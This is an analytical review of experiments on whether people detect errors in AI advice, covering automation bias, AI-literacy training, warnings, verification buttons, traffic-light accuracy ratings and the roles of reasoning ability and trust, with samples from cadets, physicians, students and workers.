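| Measure | At the lowest score | At the peak | At the highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole index | 20% | 25% | 16% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
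| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |

Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject overestimate their understanding. In their view, people with no AI background are slightly averse to AI, those with some background are the most prone to automation bias, and those with extensive background know when to question the AI and when to use it.

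The effect is modest, since going from 20% to 25% means one more changed answer in every 20 decisions. Skill at the task made at least as much difference. People who got none of the five practice rounds right changed their answer more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for those who got all five right.

The drop at the top is also less certain than the rise. Three quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on the index, so few people had much AI background. The published coefficients give the 16% figure only for a score of 1, and nobody scored above 0.9. At the highest scores anyone reached, the same formula gives about 19%, which means the people with the most AI background relied on the AI about as much as those with the least.

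A bigger problem is that the main analysis counts switches to right answers together with switches to wrong ones. The AI was right about half the time, so the switching rates don't show that 25% was too much or that 16% was about right.

Most participants also had little chance of spotting the AI's mistakes. They averaged 53% in the practice rounds, where guessing would have given 50%. People who cannot tell the two kinds of aircraft apart can only decide how far to trust the AI, because they cannot see when it is wrong. The curve therefore shows how willing people with different AI backgrounds were to defer to AI, and provides little evidence about their ability to detect its errors.

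Horowitz and Kahn also ran an analysis that comes closer to measuring error detection. Among people who had scored below 60% in practice, they compared changes that corrected a wrong answer with changes that spoiled a right one. The share that were corrections rose from around 50% at low levels of AI background to nearly 70% at high levels, which suggests better judgement and not just more or less trust. But AI knowledge may not be the explanation. Reading about algorithms does not teach people to identify enemy aircraft, and those who follow AI news may have paid more attention to the task.

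### West Point cadets

Cadets at West Point, the United States Military Academy, did much better on the same task. For *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave it to 236 cadets in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were also aged 25 or under and had attended university. This time they gave knowledge, familiarity and experience equal weight in the index, and recalculated it for both groups.

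| | Comparable public | West Point cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Average AI knowledge score (0 to 1) | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Average AI background index (0 to 1) | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 52% | 77% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of the rounds analysed | 9.0% | 3.9% |

The cadets scored nearly twice as high as the public on AI knowledge and followed wrong advice less than half as often. The analysis covered only the easier rounds, in which a careful person could see the right answer. Its percentages look low because they are shares of all those rounds, including ones in which the AI's advice was right. In a model limited to rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex and other traits, the public followed the advice 18.2% of the time and the cadets 8.3%.

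Defense One's headline, *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), presents the result as an effect of training. Kahn and colleagues are more careful in the paper. They think the cadets' training, which includes the fundamentals of AI, probably helped, but say they cannot prove it.

Their caution is reasonable because the cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point and differed from the public in much besides AI knowledge. All had military training. They were more often men (72% compared with 43%) and more often had a background in science or engineering (59% compared with 36%). They were also volunteers, as 236 of the 529 cadets invited completed the survey, for a tiny amount of course credit.

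The surveys were also three years apart. The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time chatbots and stories about their mistakes were widespread. Kahn and colleagues argue that the aircraft task does not depend on technological knowledge and that the average person's understanding of AI has probably not changed much. But they accept that some of the cadets' higher scores must come from greater exposure to AI tools since 2022. That exposure could also have made people warier of AI advice.

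Skill at the task is the rival explanation that best fits the evidence on professionals, among whom tested skill and specific training were associated with resistance to wrong advice. The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public did barely better than chance. Someone who can recognise the aircraft has a reason to reject a wrong answer from the AI, whatever they know about AI.

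The paper's statistical model gives little support to either explanation. After controlling for group, the model found no detectable association between following wrong advice and either AI background scores or practice scores, but the difference between cadets and the public remained. If AI knowledge were the main cause, people with more of it should also have followed wrong advice less often within each group. This evidence is not decisive, because it comes from 870 rounds and the model tests only for a straight-line relationship, which could miss a curve of the kind Horowitz and Kahn proposed.

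The quiz may be part of the problem, because a person could answer both of its questions without knowing anything about when AI systems fail. One question asked what types of AI there are, and the correct option was "Supervised, Unsupervised and Reinforcement Learning", which are three ways to train a system. The other asked which general statements about AI were true. Someone who had learned from experience never to trust a chatbot's citations could get both wrong.

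### Were the cadets more discerning or just more sceptical?

The cadets might have followed wrong advice less often because they followed all advice less often. They changed their answers in 14% of the rounds in which the AI or the human analyst gave advice, compared with 23% for the public. They also had a lower opinion of AI's accuracy. Among the public, the share who thought AI was on balance more accurate than humans was 27 percentage points higher than the share who disagreed. Among the cadets, it was 7 points lower.

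The cadets do not seem to have been merely more suspicious than the public, since that should have made them reject more correct advice as well. Kahn and colleagues found that the rate of algorithm aversion, which they define as rejecting correct advice, was almost the same in both groups, at 45.1% for the public and 44.4% for the cadets.

But those two figures probably do not measure rejection. The paper describes an analysis of cases in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. The 702 members of the public did five easier rounds each, and four of the nine experimental conditions included AI advice, so they should have received advice in about 1,560 rounds. With only two possible answers and advice that was right half of the time, about 780 of those rounds would have contradicted the first answer. The paper counts 1,592 rounds, close to the total with AI advice, so it seems to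 include rounds in which the AI agreed with the person and to count someone who kept a right answer that the AI had just confirmed as having rejected its advice.

If half of the advice was right, the published counts suggest that both groups changed to the AI's right answer in roughly a tenth of the rounds where its advice was right. Judging by their practice scores, the cadets had fewer wrong answers to correct, so they seem to have accepted good advice at least as readily as the public while accepting much less bad advice. That would mean they were better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious of the AI. This conclusion is tentative because the cadets' figure comes from only about 29 changed answers.

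The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when they were told the adviser had been extensively tested as when they were told it was still in testing. The description made almost no difference to comparable members of the public. Considering how well an AI has been tested is a sensible habit that AI education could plausibly teach. It could not have helped the cadets here, because the researchers made the well-tested adviser wrong as often as the other one.

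Even if West Point's teaching deserves the credit, few soldiers receive that teaching. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is probably not typical of what the average member of the military gets.

### Israeli personnel and decisions to strike

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), a paper in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, describes two experiments with a much larger military group, 2,015 Israeli personnel, using a replica of an AI system that helps soldiers choose targets. These experiments instead found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

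The study compared intelligence about targets from AI with intelligence from human analysts. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* explains that the researchers wanted to know whether personnel would defer to AI because it seemed objective and efficient, or prefer people because of doubts about AI's limits and who would be accountable. In the essay *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers. The difference was largest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage to civilians and their property. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

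This makes it harder to treat the West Point result as typical of soldiers. The cadets were about as willing to change their answers for an AI as for a human analyst, while the Israeli personnel clearly preferred the human source. The stakes may explain the difference, since the cadets only had to identify aircraft in a survey, while the Israeli personnel had to imagine approving an attack that could kill civilians.

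Willingness to approve a strike shows how much people trust a source, but not whether the information was correct or whether they could tell if it was. The Israeli finding is therefore not evidence that the personnel were good at catching AI errors.

Distrusting a system's output can be as dangerous as trusting it. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They say that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew rejected that output under extreme stress.

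People may also be more cautious in a survey than in real operations. Shereshevsky warns that the finding comes from a single study with clear limitations. He also imagines an AI system that produces fifty targets a day, where human analysts might have found a hundred in a year. People making fifty decisions a day may not examine each one as carefully as they would a scenario in an experiment. But realistic simulations described by the Australian Army Research Centre suggest that people do not always take an AI tool's data into account, so people in real operations may not defer to it either.

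In the Israeli experiments, more detailed information about the target removed the gap between the AI and human sources. According to the abstract, explanations also led to more thoughtful evaluation of the AI's recommendations. The personnel received facts about the case that they could weigh using their existing military knowledge, but they learned nothing new about how AI works in general.

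## Can training and warnings improve error detection?

The West Point cadets differed from the public in many ways, so we can't attribute their better results to their AI lessons. Researchers can avoid this problem by giving people lessons or warnings and then measuring how well they judge AI answers. If a lesson improves detection rather than just making people more suspicious, they should reject more wrong answers without rejecting more right ones.

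### Physicians with 20 hours of AI training

Qazi and colleagues tested whether AI-trained physicians could still be misled by AI. Their randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran from June to August 2025 with 44 physicians from several medical institutions in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training, which covered what large language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

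Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside conventional diagnostic resources. Half were offered error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three other physicians, who did not know which group an answer came from, scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

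| | Error-free advice | Advice wrong in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages include the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the whole gap came from the other three cases, and physicians offered wrong advice chose the correct diagnosis only about 62% of the time. The effect was probably larger among physicians who read the wrong advice, since NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT.

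The trial is good evidence that trained physicians remain vulnerable to AI errors. It does not show whether the training helped, because every physician had received it and there was no untrained group for comparison.

The gap reflects both the harm done by wrong advice and the help that the group with flawed advice missed, since the comparison group had correct advice on every case. Suppose that physicians without any AI would have chosen the correct diagnosis 82% of the time. Correct advice would then have added 8.5 points, and the flawed set would have taken away about 6. Training may even widen a gap of this kind by helping physicians make better use of good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that AI support brings larger benefits when it comes with AI-literacy training.

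People can also score low even when they detect an error. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) points out that people may rightly decide not to rely on a model but still be unable to solve the problem themselves. In the Pakistan study, a physician who saw that ChatGPT's diagnosis was wrong but could not find the right one would have lost marks, much as one who believed it would.

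### A two-by-two design

To isolate the effect of training, researchers would have to randomly assign physicians to receive it or not, and randomly assign the physicians in each group to sound or flawed advice. The trial in Pakistan had two of the four groups this design requires.

| First-choice diagnosis correct | Error-free advice | Advice wrong in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Trained physicians | 90.5% | 76.1% |
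| Untrained physicians | Not tested | Not tested |

Interpreting the 76.1% requires the two missing figures, untrained physicians' scores with sound and with flawed advice. If they scored 90% with sound advice and 62% with flawed advice, training would have roughly halved the drop caused by flawed advice without lowering scores when the advice was sound. If they scored 90% and 76%, training would have had no effect. If they scored 96% and 70%, training would have raised scores by about 6 points when the advice was flawed and lowered them by about 6 when it was sound, as one would expect if it had made physicians more distrustful of the advice in general.

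The results would be easier to interpret if trained and untrained groups had also worked without AI. Their scores would show how much of each gap came from the harm done by wrong recommendations and how much from missing the help of correct ones. Asking physicians to mark each recommendation as right or wrong would also measure detection directly, whether or not they could supply a better diagnosis.

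The main obstacle is sample size. The effect of training on vulnerability is the difference between two gaps, each with its own margin of error. To estimate it as precisely as Qazi and colleagues estimated their single gap, researchers would need about four times as many physicians, or 176, and would have to offer half of them the 20-hour course.

*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) also lacks an untrained comparison group. It describes an exercise in which 185 second-year medical students heard a lecture on the capabilities and limitations of AI, ranked the possible diagnoses for a case, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students, worsened for 26 and stayed the same for 94. Students whose first rankings were least accurate improved the most.

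Students whose rankings improved and students whose rankings worsened both rated the AI as more influential than students whose accuracy did not change. Hayden and colleagues concluded that the students did not reliably distinguish helpful from harmful influence. However, a student who changed a ranking because of the chatbot would be right to call it influential whether the change helped or hurt. The 26 students whose rankings worsened are better evidence of a problem, although some of them may have misread sound advice. The exercise can't show whether the lecture improved error detection, increased distrust or did neither, because every student who used the chatbot had already heard it.

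### Lessons for school students

Two experiments in schools included untaught students, unlike the trial in Pakistan. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned students in their last year of high school to a control group or to read a text about how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it properly. The students then solved mathematical puzzles with recommendations from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. Everyone saw both right and wrong recommendations, so the control group showed how untaught students respond to each.

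Students adopted 52.1% of the wrong suggestions. The text did not significantly reduce this share, but it did make students ignore more of the correct advice, according to a summary from the University of Warwick.

A longer and more practical lesson had better results. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) ran a two-hour workshop for students aged 13 to 15 at a French school. The students learned why language models give incomplete or wrong answers. They also practised predicting whether a prompt would get a useful response, checking the response and revising the prompt.

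Two days later, 116 students, 76 who had attended and 40 who had not, worked on six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. Three of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed, so they were likely to produce a vague or incomplete answer.

| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted an incomplete prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a complete prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
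| Asked a follow-up question after accepting an incomplete prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average score on the problems (out of 20) | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The workshop may not have improved students' judgement, even though those who took it rejected more of the bad prompts and hardly more of the good ones. Clerc and colleagues calculated d′ (the measure of discrimination) for each student, and the averages were 0.53 with the workshop and 0.28 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These figures measure how well students judged prompts, which is a different skill from judging answers.

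After accepting a suggested prompt, students also judged whether the chatbot's response was correct. The workshop students' judgments depended more on whether the prompt had been complete, as you would expect if they were noticing poor answers. This is the most encouraging sign from any of these lessons that teaching people about AI can improve error detection as well as raise suspicion.

This result is tentative. The school assigned whole classes to the workshop according to the timetable, so the classes may have differed in scientific ability, which the researchers did not measure. They also excluded 27 students who attended the workshop but missed the test session. The test came only two days after the workshop, so it does not show whether the habits lasted.

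The content of the lessons may explain why the workshop did better than the text. Practice in comparing a response with the original task gives students something to check, but reading that ChatGPT makes mistakes doesn't help them decide which answers to doubt. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* discusses a more targeted approach, in which researchers look for the kinds of question a model often gets wrong and teach users not to rely on it for those. The paper found such error patterns in the models and datasets it examined, but an earlier attempt at this approach had not made people more accurate when they worked with the model.

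### Warnings that AI can be wrong

Warnings cost much less than workshops, and chatbot companies already display them. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, tested warnings in three experiments on an invented medical task. Participants classified pictures of tissue samples as diseased or healthy according to whether dark or light cells were more common. A simulated AI suggested an answer for each of 60 samples. It was wrong about 10 of them, the ones with a particular 60/40 mixture of dark and light cells.

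The first experiment, with 175 university students, compared two ways of describing the AI's accuracy. One group read that 20% of its recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third read neither. The second and third experiments used a general warning that AI systems can be biased or make mistakes.

The table shows how often people misclassified the samples on which the AI was wrong. For comparison, it also shows how often they rejected correct advice by misclassifying samples with the opposite mixture, on which the AI was right. The d′ values are calculated from the published averages.

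| Experiment and message | Followed wrong advice | Rejected right advice | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: No information | 29% | 5% | 2.2 |
| 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 6% | 2.4 |
| 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% | 2.6 |
| 2: No warning | 30% | 6% | 2.1 |
| 2: General warning | 17% | 6% | 2.5 |
| 3: No warning | 35% | 3% | 2.3 |
| 3: General warning | 32% | 5% | 2.1 |

In the first two experiments, people who had read about the AI's errors got better at detecting them: they followed much less of its wrong advice, with little or no increase in how much of its right advice they rejected. The evidence from the first experiment is weaker than the table suggests, because the "20% wrong" group differed reliably from the uninformed group only in the later part of the AI-assisted phase, and never differed reliably from the "80% correct" group.

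The third experiment repeated the second with 243 new participants, and the warning made no reliable difference while the AI was on. Across both experiments, people followed about 24% of the wrong advice with the warning and 32% without it. A warning like this may well help, but less than the second experiment alone suggests.

Vicente and Matute also asked participants afterwards whether they had noticed any errors in the AI's recommendations. In the second experiment, 93% of the warned group and 81.6% of the unwarned group said yes. This is a weaker measure than participants' decisions, because someone who noticed only one error out of ten could answer yes. People who had just read that AI makes mistakes may also have been more willing to report them. In the third experiment, the gap was much smaller, with about 85% of the warned group and 81% of the unwarned group saying yes.

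Knowing that the AI made errors did not stop people from following its advice. In the first experiment, the uninformed group estimated the AI's error rate most accurately, at 22% compared with a true rate of 17%, but also followed wrong advice most often.

After the first 60 samples, the researchers switched the AI off to see whether people would keep making its mistake. In the third experiment, participants who had worked with the AI without a warning misclassified 24% of the samples it used to get wrong. Those who had been warned misclassified 15%, and a group that never had the AI's help misclassified 6%. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning gave some protection, because only the unwarned group did reliably worse than the group without AI. But the difference between the warned and unwarned groups was not statistically significant.

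These participants needed no special knowledge to catch the errors, since people working without AI misclassified only 4% of the critical samples during the first phase. A warning can remind such participants to look carefully, but it would probably help less when people don't know the subject.

### When warnings make no difference

The warning displayed under ChatGPT's answers made almost no difference in a trial with 186 fourth-year medical students. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, asked the students to choose between two diagnoses in each of three cases. After each choice, the students read an explanation attributed to ChatGPT that supported the other diagnosis. Half also saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that they should check important information. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the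 warning and 15.3% without it.

The students had already chosen an answer and seldom changed it, so the warning could do little to reduce their reliance on ChatGPT further. Kıyak and colleagues suggest that the students' opinion of ChatGPT was already almost as low as it could be. The trial could not have shown better error detection, because the researchers had written each case to fit both diagnoses, so ChatGPT's advice was never clearly wrong.

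Warnings in stronger language may do harm. In experiments with an image-sorting AI that got steadily worse, Peters and Scharlau tested whether encouraging people to distrust its advice helps. TRR 318, the research programme behind the study, reports that calling for scepticism did not improve performance and tended to make it worse. General distrust would have this effect when much of the advice is still good.

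A warning can also change behaviour in ways that have little to do with catching mistakes. Nagashima, Hladký and Rief (2026), in *Warning about AI fallibility increases help-seeking in a math intelligent tutor*, gave 252 school students one of two versions of a mathematics tutoring program, identical except that one warned of possible errors. The warned students asked for more hints, which doesn't show that they caught more mistakes. They may have wanted to double-check what they had been told, or the warning may have made them less sure of themselves.

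### Shorter answers and constant doubt

Developers can also change how a chatbot writes. Li and colleagues had earlier found that learners reported only about 15% of a statistics chatbot's errors. They suspected that learners trusted the chatbot too much and had too much text to process, so in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* they tested one version that always expressed uncertainty and another that gave shorter answers.

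The shorter answers helped learners detect errors that involved a logical fallacy. A reader can find such an error by noticing that one step in the answer does not follow from another, which is easier when the answer has fewer sentences. Shortening a well-reasoned answer does not make a false fact in it easier to detect in this way, because the reader has to check the fact against a source outside the chatbot. The shorter answers did not lead learners to use other resources more.

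Learners who used the uncertain chatbot adopted fewer of its incorrect responses, but the effects on their learning were mixed. The chatbot expressed doubt about everything, so its tone didn't indicate which answers were wrong. A learner who took the doubt seriously would have had reason to discount the right answers too. The lower adoption of wrong answers therefore looks more like general distrust than better detection. Li and colleagues see a need for more credible signals and for ways to keep learners engaged when they stop using the chatbot.

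A warm manner, by contrast, seems to have made people more accepting of a chatbot's answers in general in the fact-checking experiment by Yazan and colleagues. Half of the participants used a chatbot that opened with "Amazing question!" and added emojis. Their odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice those of participants who used a neutral chatbot. The estimated increase for right answers was almost as large, though less certain. A neutral tone would therefore probably reduce acceptance of both right and wrong answers.

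### Buttons for checking an answer

In *Chat but Verify*, researchers at Penn State University and the University of Georgia combined a conversational chatbot with tools for checking it. Liao and Sundar told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person asked it one question and received false information in a style that was either more or less conversational. One false claim was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer.

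The assistant came with one of four checking options: a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect, a button users had to click to continue, an optional button, or nothing. Participants rated the information as more credible when the assistant was more conversational, even when the claim was absurd.

The icon alone did not help. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports that trust fell only among people who clicked a button to check the answer. Nearly half of those given a choice clicked it. They may have been more sceptical from the start, but other participants were required to click.

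The button let users see whether evidence supported the claim, so it supplied some of the subject knowledge they lacked. A check of this kind should lower trust in false answers and raise it in true ones, which no general warning can do. Liao and Sundar could not test whether it raises trust in true answers, because their assistant gave everyone misinformation. Checking made people trust false information less, but the study does not show whether it made them better at telling false from true.

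Optional tools also don't help people who never check. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, every chatbot answer had a web search button below it, but 63 of the 199 participants never opened an ordinary web page. Participants who trusted chatbots more, and so were more likely to believe a wrong answer, were much less likely to look anything up.

### A traffic light for each answer

A warning attached to particular answers could direct users' attention to the ones that need checking. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested such a warning on 72 AI-trained physicians. As in the team's first trial, each physician diagnosed six cases and could consult a chatbot, this time ChatGPT-5.1. For every physician, the chatbot's recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the cases.

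Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The other half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and an accuracy rating for each recommendation, shown with a colour-coded traffic light. Each rating was the average of three judgements, made by language models from different families. Physicians who saw the extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

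This comparison is fairer than the one in the first trial because both groups received the same mixture of good and bad advice, so the 7.6-point difference is not inflated by help that only one group received. It may still combine two benefits, since a red light can make physicians doubt a wrong recommendation and a green light can encourage them to accept a right one. General distrust of the advice probably doesn't explain the difference, because half of the advice was sound and rejecting it would have lowered physicians' scores.

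The physicians did not necessarily become better at detecting errors themselves. The three other models had already assessed each recommendation, so a physician could improve simply by trusting the traffic light. Errors were also easier for the traffic light to flag than they would be in a hospital, because Qazi and colleagues had planted them and the other models were not especially likely to make the same ones. When a chatbot makes an unplanted mistake that the other models share, all three may approve it, and the physician will see a green light beside a wrong diagnosis.

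## Do education, reasoning ability and attitudes predict who catches errors?

People differ in schooling, reasoning ability and opinions of AI before they receive any lesson or warning about it, and these differences could affect how well they check an answer on a subject they have never studied. Suppose a history teacher asks a chatbot to explain a tenancy agreement. The teacher's education may have provided useful background facts or a habit of looking things up, or it may only have made the teacher confident enough to judge the contract without help.

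Reasoning ability could help even someone with little schooling, because a careful reader can notice when a conclusion doesn't follow from the facts. Psychologists call the ability to solve unfamiliar problems "fluid intelligence" and the tendency to enjoy and seek out hard thinking "need for cognition". Someone who reasons well but dislikes the effort may never check an AI's answers, and someone who thinks highly of AI may see no reason to.

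### Reviewers who like AI and reviewers who doubt it

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) studied effort and attitudes with 2,784 online workers. Each worker saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports and, for each table, judged whether a figure supposedly extracted by an AI was correct. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves. They scored only the last seven judgements, and the figure was wrong in four of those.

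According to the *International AI Safety Report*, people in this experiment corrected fewer wrong suggestions both when correction took effort and when they viewed AI favourably. Neither finding shows that people became worse at telling correct suggestions from wrong ones.

To test the effect of effort, Beck and colleagues made half of the workers type in the correct figure whenever they called a suggestion wrong. These workers missed more errors than the others but rejected fewer correct suggestions. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% versus 66%), though the difference disappeared in a statistical model that allowed for other traits. The extra work seems to have made people more reluctant to flag a figure. It may also have prevented some false alarms, because workers who searched the table for a better figure and found none had a reason to accept the AI's.

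Among the 1,230 workers who had completed a survey about AI a week earlier, Beck and colleagues found that those with less favourable views of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall. Attitudes predicted performance better than demographic traits did.

But the sceptics also rejected more correct suggestions, and their suspicion helped because four of the seven figures were wrong. A company that hired sceptics to review a fairly reliable AI would probably catch more errors but might be less accurate overall.

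Medical research provides little evidence on whether attitudes to AI predict who catches errors. Of the studies Jackson and colleagues reviewed, 11 measured attitudes to AI before people used it, but none tested whether those attitudes affected performance. People with negative attitudes agreed with the AI less often, but they would be expected to do so whether its advice was good or bad.

### Reasoning ability and tempting wrong answers

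Reasoning ability seems more likely to improve detection itself. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested this with seven puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem, in which a wrong answer comes to mind at once and the right one takes thought. Participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which had hidden instructions to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

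In the first of three experiments, 359 people worked on puzzles in a laboratory. Those without the chatbot got 46% right. Those with it got 71% right when its answer was correct and 32% when its answer was wrong, although they consulted it on only about half the puzzles. When they did consult it, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.6. Shaw and Nave call the uncritical adoption of an AI's answer "cognitive surrender".

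They also gave participants a two-minute test of fluid intelligence and short questionnaires on need for cognition and trust in AI. The table shows how each trait related to surrender across all three experiments (1,372 participants). It covers cases in which participants consulted the chatbot, received a wrong answer, and either adopted it or overrode it with the right one. Participants adopted the wrong answer in 79% of these cases. The last column shows what each odds ratio would mean for a person who otherwise had a 79% chance of adopting it.

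| Trait, one standard deviation higher | Odds ratio for adopting the wrong answer | A 79% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI | 4.36 | 94% |
| Need for cognition | 0.46 | 63% |
| Fluid intelligence | 0.37 | 58% |

These differences are large, but for these puzzles reasoning ability is almost the same thing as subject knowledge. A person who can work out that the ball costs €0.05 has an answer that conflicts with the chatbot's €0.10. Fluid intelligence would be much less useful for spotting a false date or an invented drug interaction, because reasoning can't supply the missing fact. The measure also credits only people who found the right answer, so it combines noticing an error with solving the puzzle.

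In the second experiment, neither fluid intelligence nor need for cognition predicted how often people who consulted the chatbot followed its advice. This does not necessarily contradict the table, because the analysis appears to combine right and wrong advice. A good reasoner could follow more of the right advice and less of the wrong advice, yet still follow the chatbot about as often as the average person.

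Shaw and Nave's puzzles, which have a built-in trap, are a narrow basis for advice to managers, although Wharton Executive Education (2026), part of the university where they work, says the findings matter to anyone who manages people. Mizrak, Karakaya and Vatansever Durmaz (2026), in *Cognitive Performance Under AI Advice*, used tasks closer to ordinary work. They gave 780 employees in Türkiye 24 decisions, such as choosing suppliers and scheduling staff. Each decision came with the relevant evidence and an AI recommendation, which was wrong half of the time. They avoided specialist terms so that knowledge of a particular job would matter less.

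Employees who did better on a 16-question reasoning test also tended to do better on the eight decisions that focused on error detection (correlation 0.42). If both scores follow a bell curve, the better reasoner of two randomly chosen employees would also have the higher error-detection score about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

This suggests that reasoning ability helps people outside their own field, at least when they are shown the evidence needed to expose the error. It is weaker evidence that good reasoners are harder to mislead, because the score counts correct final decisions, and good reasoners were probably right more often even before they saw the AI's recommendation.

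Trust in AI, by contrast, had almost no correlation with employees' overall accuracy (−0.01), even though it strongly predicted surrender in Shaw and Nave's experiments. Trust may make people accept more advice, whether right or wrong, which would explain both results. Half of the recommendations to the employees were right, so those who trusted AI may have gained as much from the good advice as they lost from the bad. In the emissions experiment, most of the scored suggestions were wrong, so favourable views of AI did more harm than good.

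### Willingness to think hard

Need for cognition seems to make people harder to sway, but some of that resistance has little to do with spotting errors. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people with a higher need for cognition consulted the chatbot less often, which partly protected them because they saw fewer of its wrong answers. Once people consulted it, need for cognition did not reliably predict whether they followed it. The protective effect in the table appeared only when the researchers combined all three experiments.

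Earlier research cited in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* also found that people with a low need for cognition were more likely to rely too much on AI. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants answer questions about science, logic and probability, then discuss some of them with a chatbot that argued for an answer the researchers had assigned. Across three experiments, the chatbot's success rate was 3.9 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in need for cognition. This figure combines arguments for right and wrong answers, so some of the resistance will have kept people from correcting their own mistakes.

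People who enjoy thinking might rely on AI more. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, an experiment with dermatologists, the researchers predicted that a higher need for cognition would increase both trust in the system and reliance on it. They based this partly on earlier findings that analytical thinkers were more likely to change a decision after using an algorithm. People who make the effort to follow an AI's argument may be persuaded by it.

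Shaw and Nave's third experiment tested whether people would judge the chatbot's answers more accurately if they had more reason to think. Half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they were right. The d′ values below are calculated from the published rates for puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot.

| | Overrode wrong answers | Overrode right answers | d′ |
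|---|---|---|---|
| No payment or feedback | 20.0% | 12.4% | 0.3 |
| Payment and feedback | 42.3% | 7.8% | 1.2 |

Participants who received payment and feedback rejected more wrong answers and fewer right ones, so they had become better at telling the two apart. Many people evidently don't use all their reasoning ability. Even with payment and feedback, though, participants followed more than half of the wrong answers.

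It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the money. In the emissions experiment, Beck and colleagues offered a £0.75 bonus to the most accurate 10% of workers, and it made no consistent difference. Most workers had little chance of winning it, and none received feedback.

Jones and colleagues tested feedback without paying participants extra for right answers. In the final conversation of one experiment, the chatbot argued against a participant's correct answer. If it had been wrong in every earlier conversation, it talked 21% of participants who had received feedback out of the right answer, compared with 48% of those who had not. But if it had always been right before, feedback made participants easier to mislead, and the chatbot changed the minds of 67% with feedback and 38% without. Participants learned from feedback how far to trust the chatbot, but this does not help people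 spot a reliable chatbot's occasional mistake.

### Age and gender

Age and gender are poor guides to who will catch an error. In the medical advice study by Denecke and Gabarron, neither trait had a detectable association with trust in the chatbot's replies. Women's and men's average trust differed by only about 0.14 points on a seven-point scale, after adjustment for other traits, while inaccurate advice lowered trust by 2 points. As with health literacy, this analysis of average trust could have missed a difference in how well people detect errors.

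Other experiments suggest that older people are somewhat less likely to accept AI advice. In *Algorithm, expert, or both?*, the likelihood of relying on an AI's advice, with good and bad advice counted together, fell by 0.36 percentage points with each year of age, or about 11 points over 30 years. Gender made no detectable difference.

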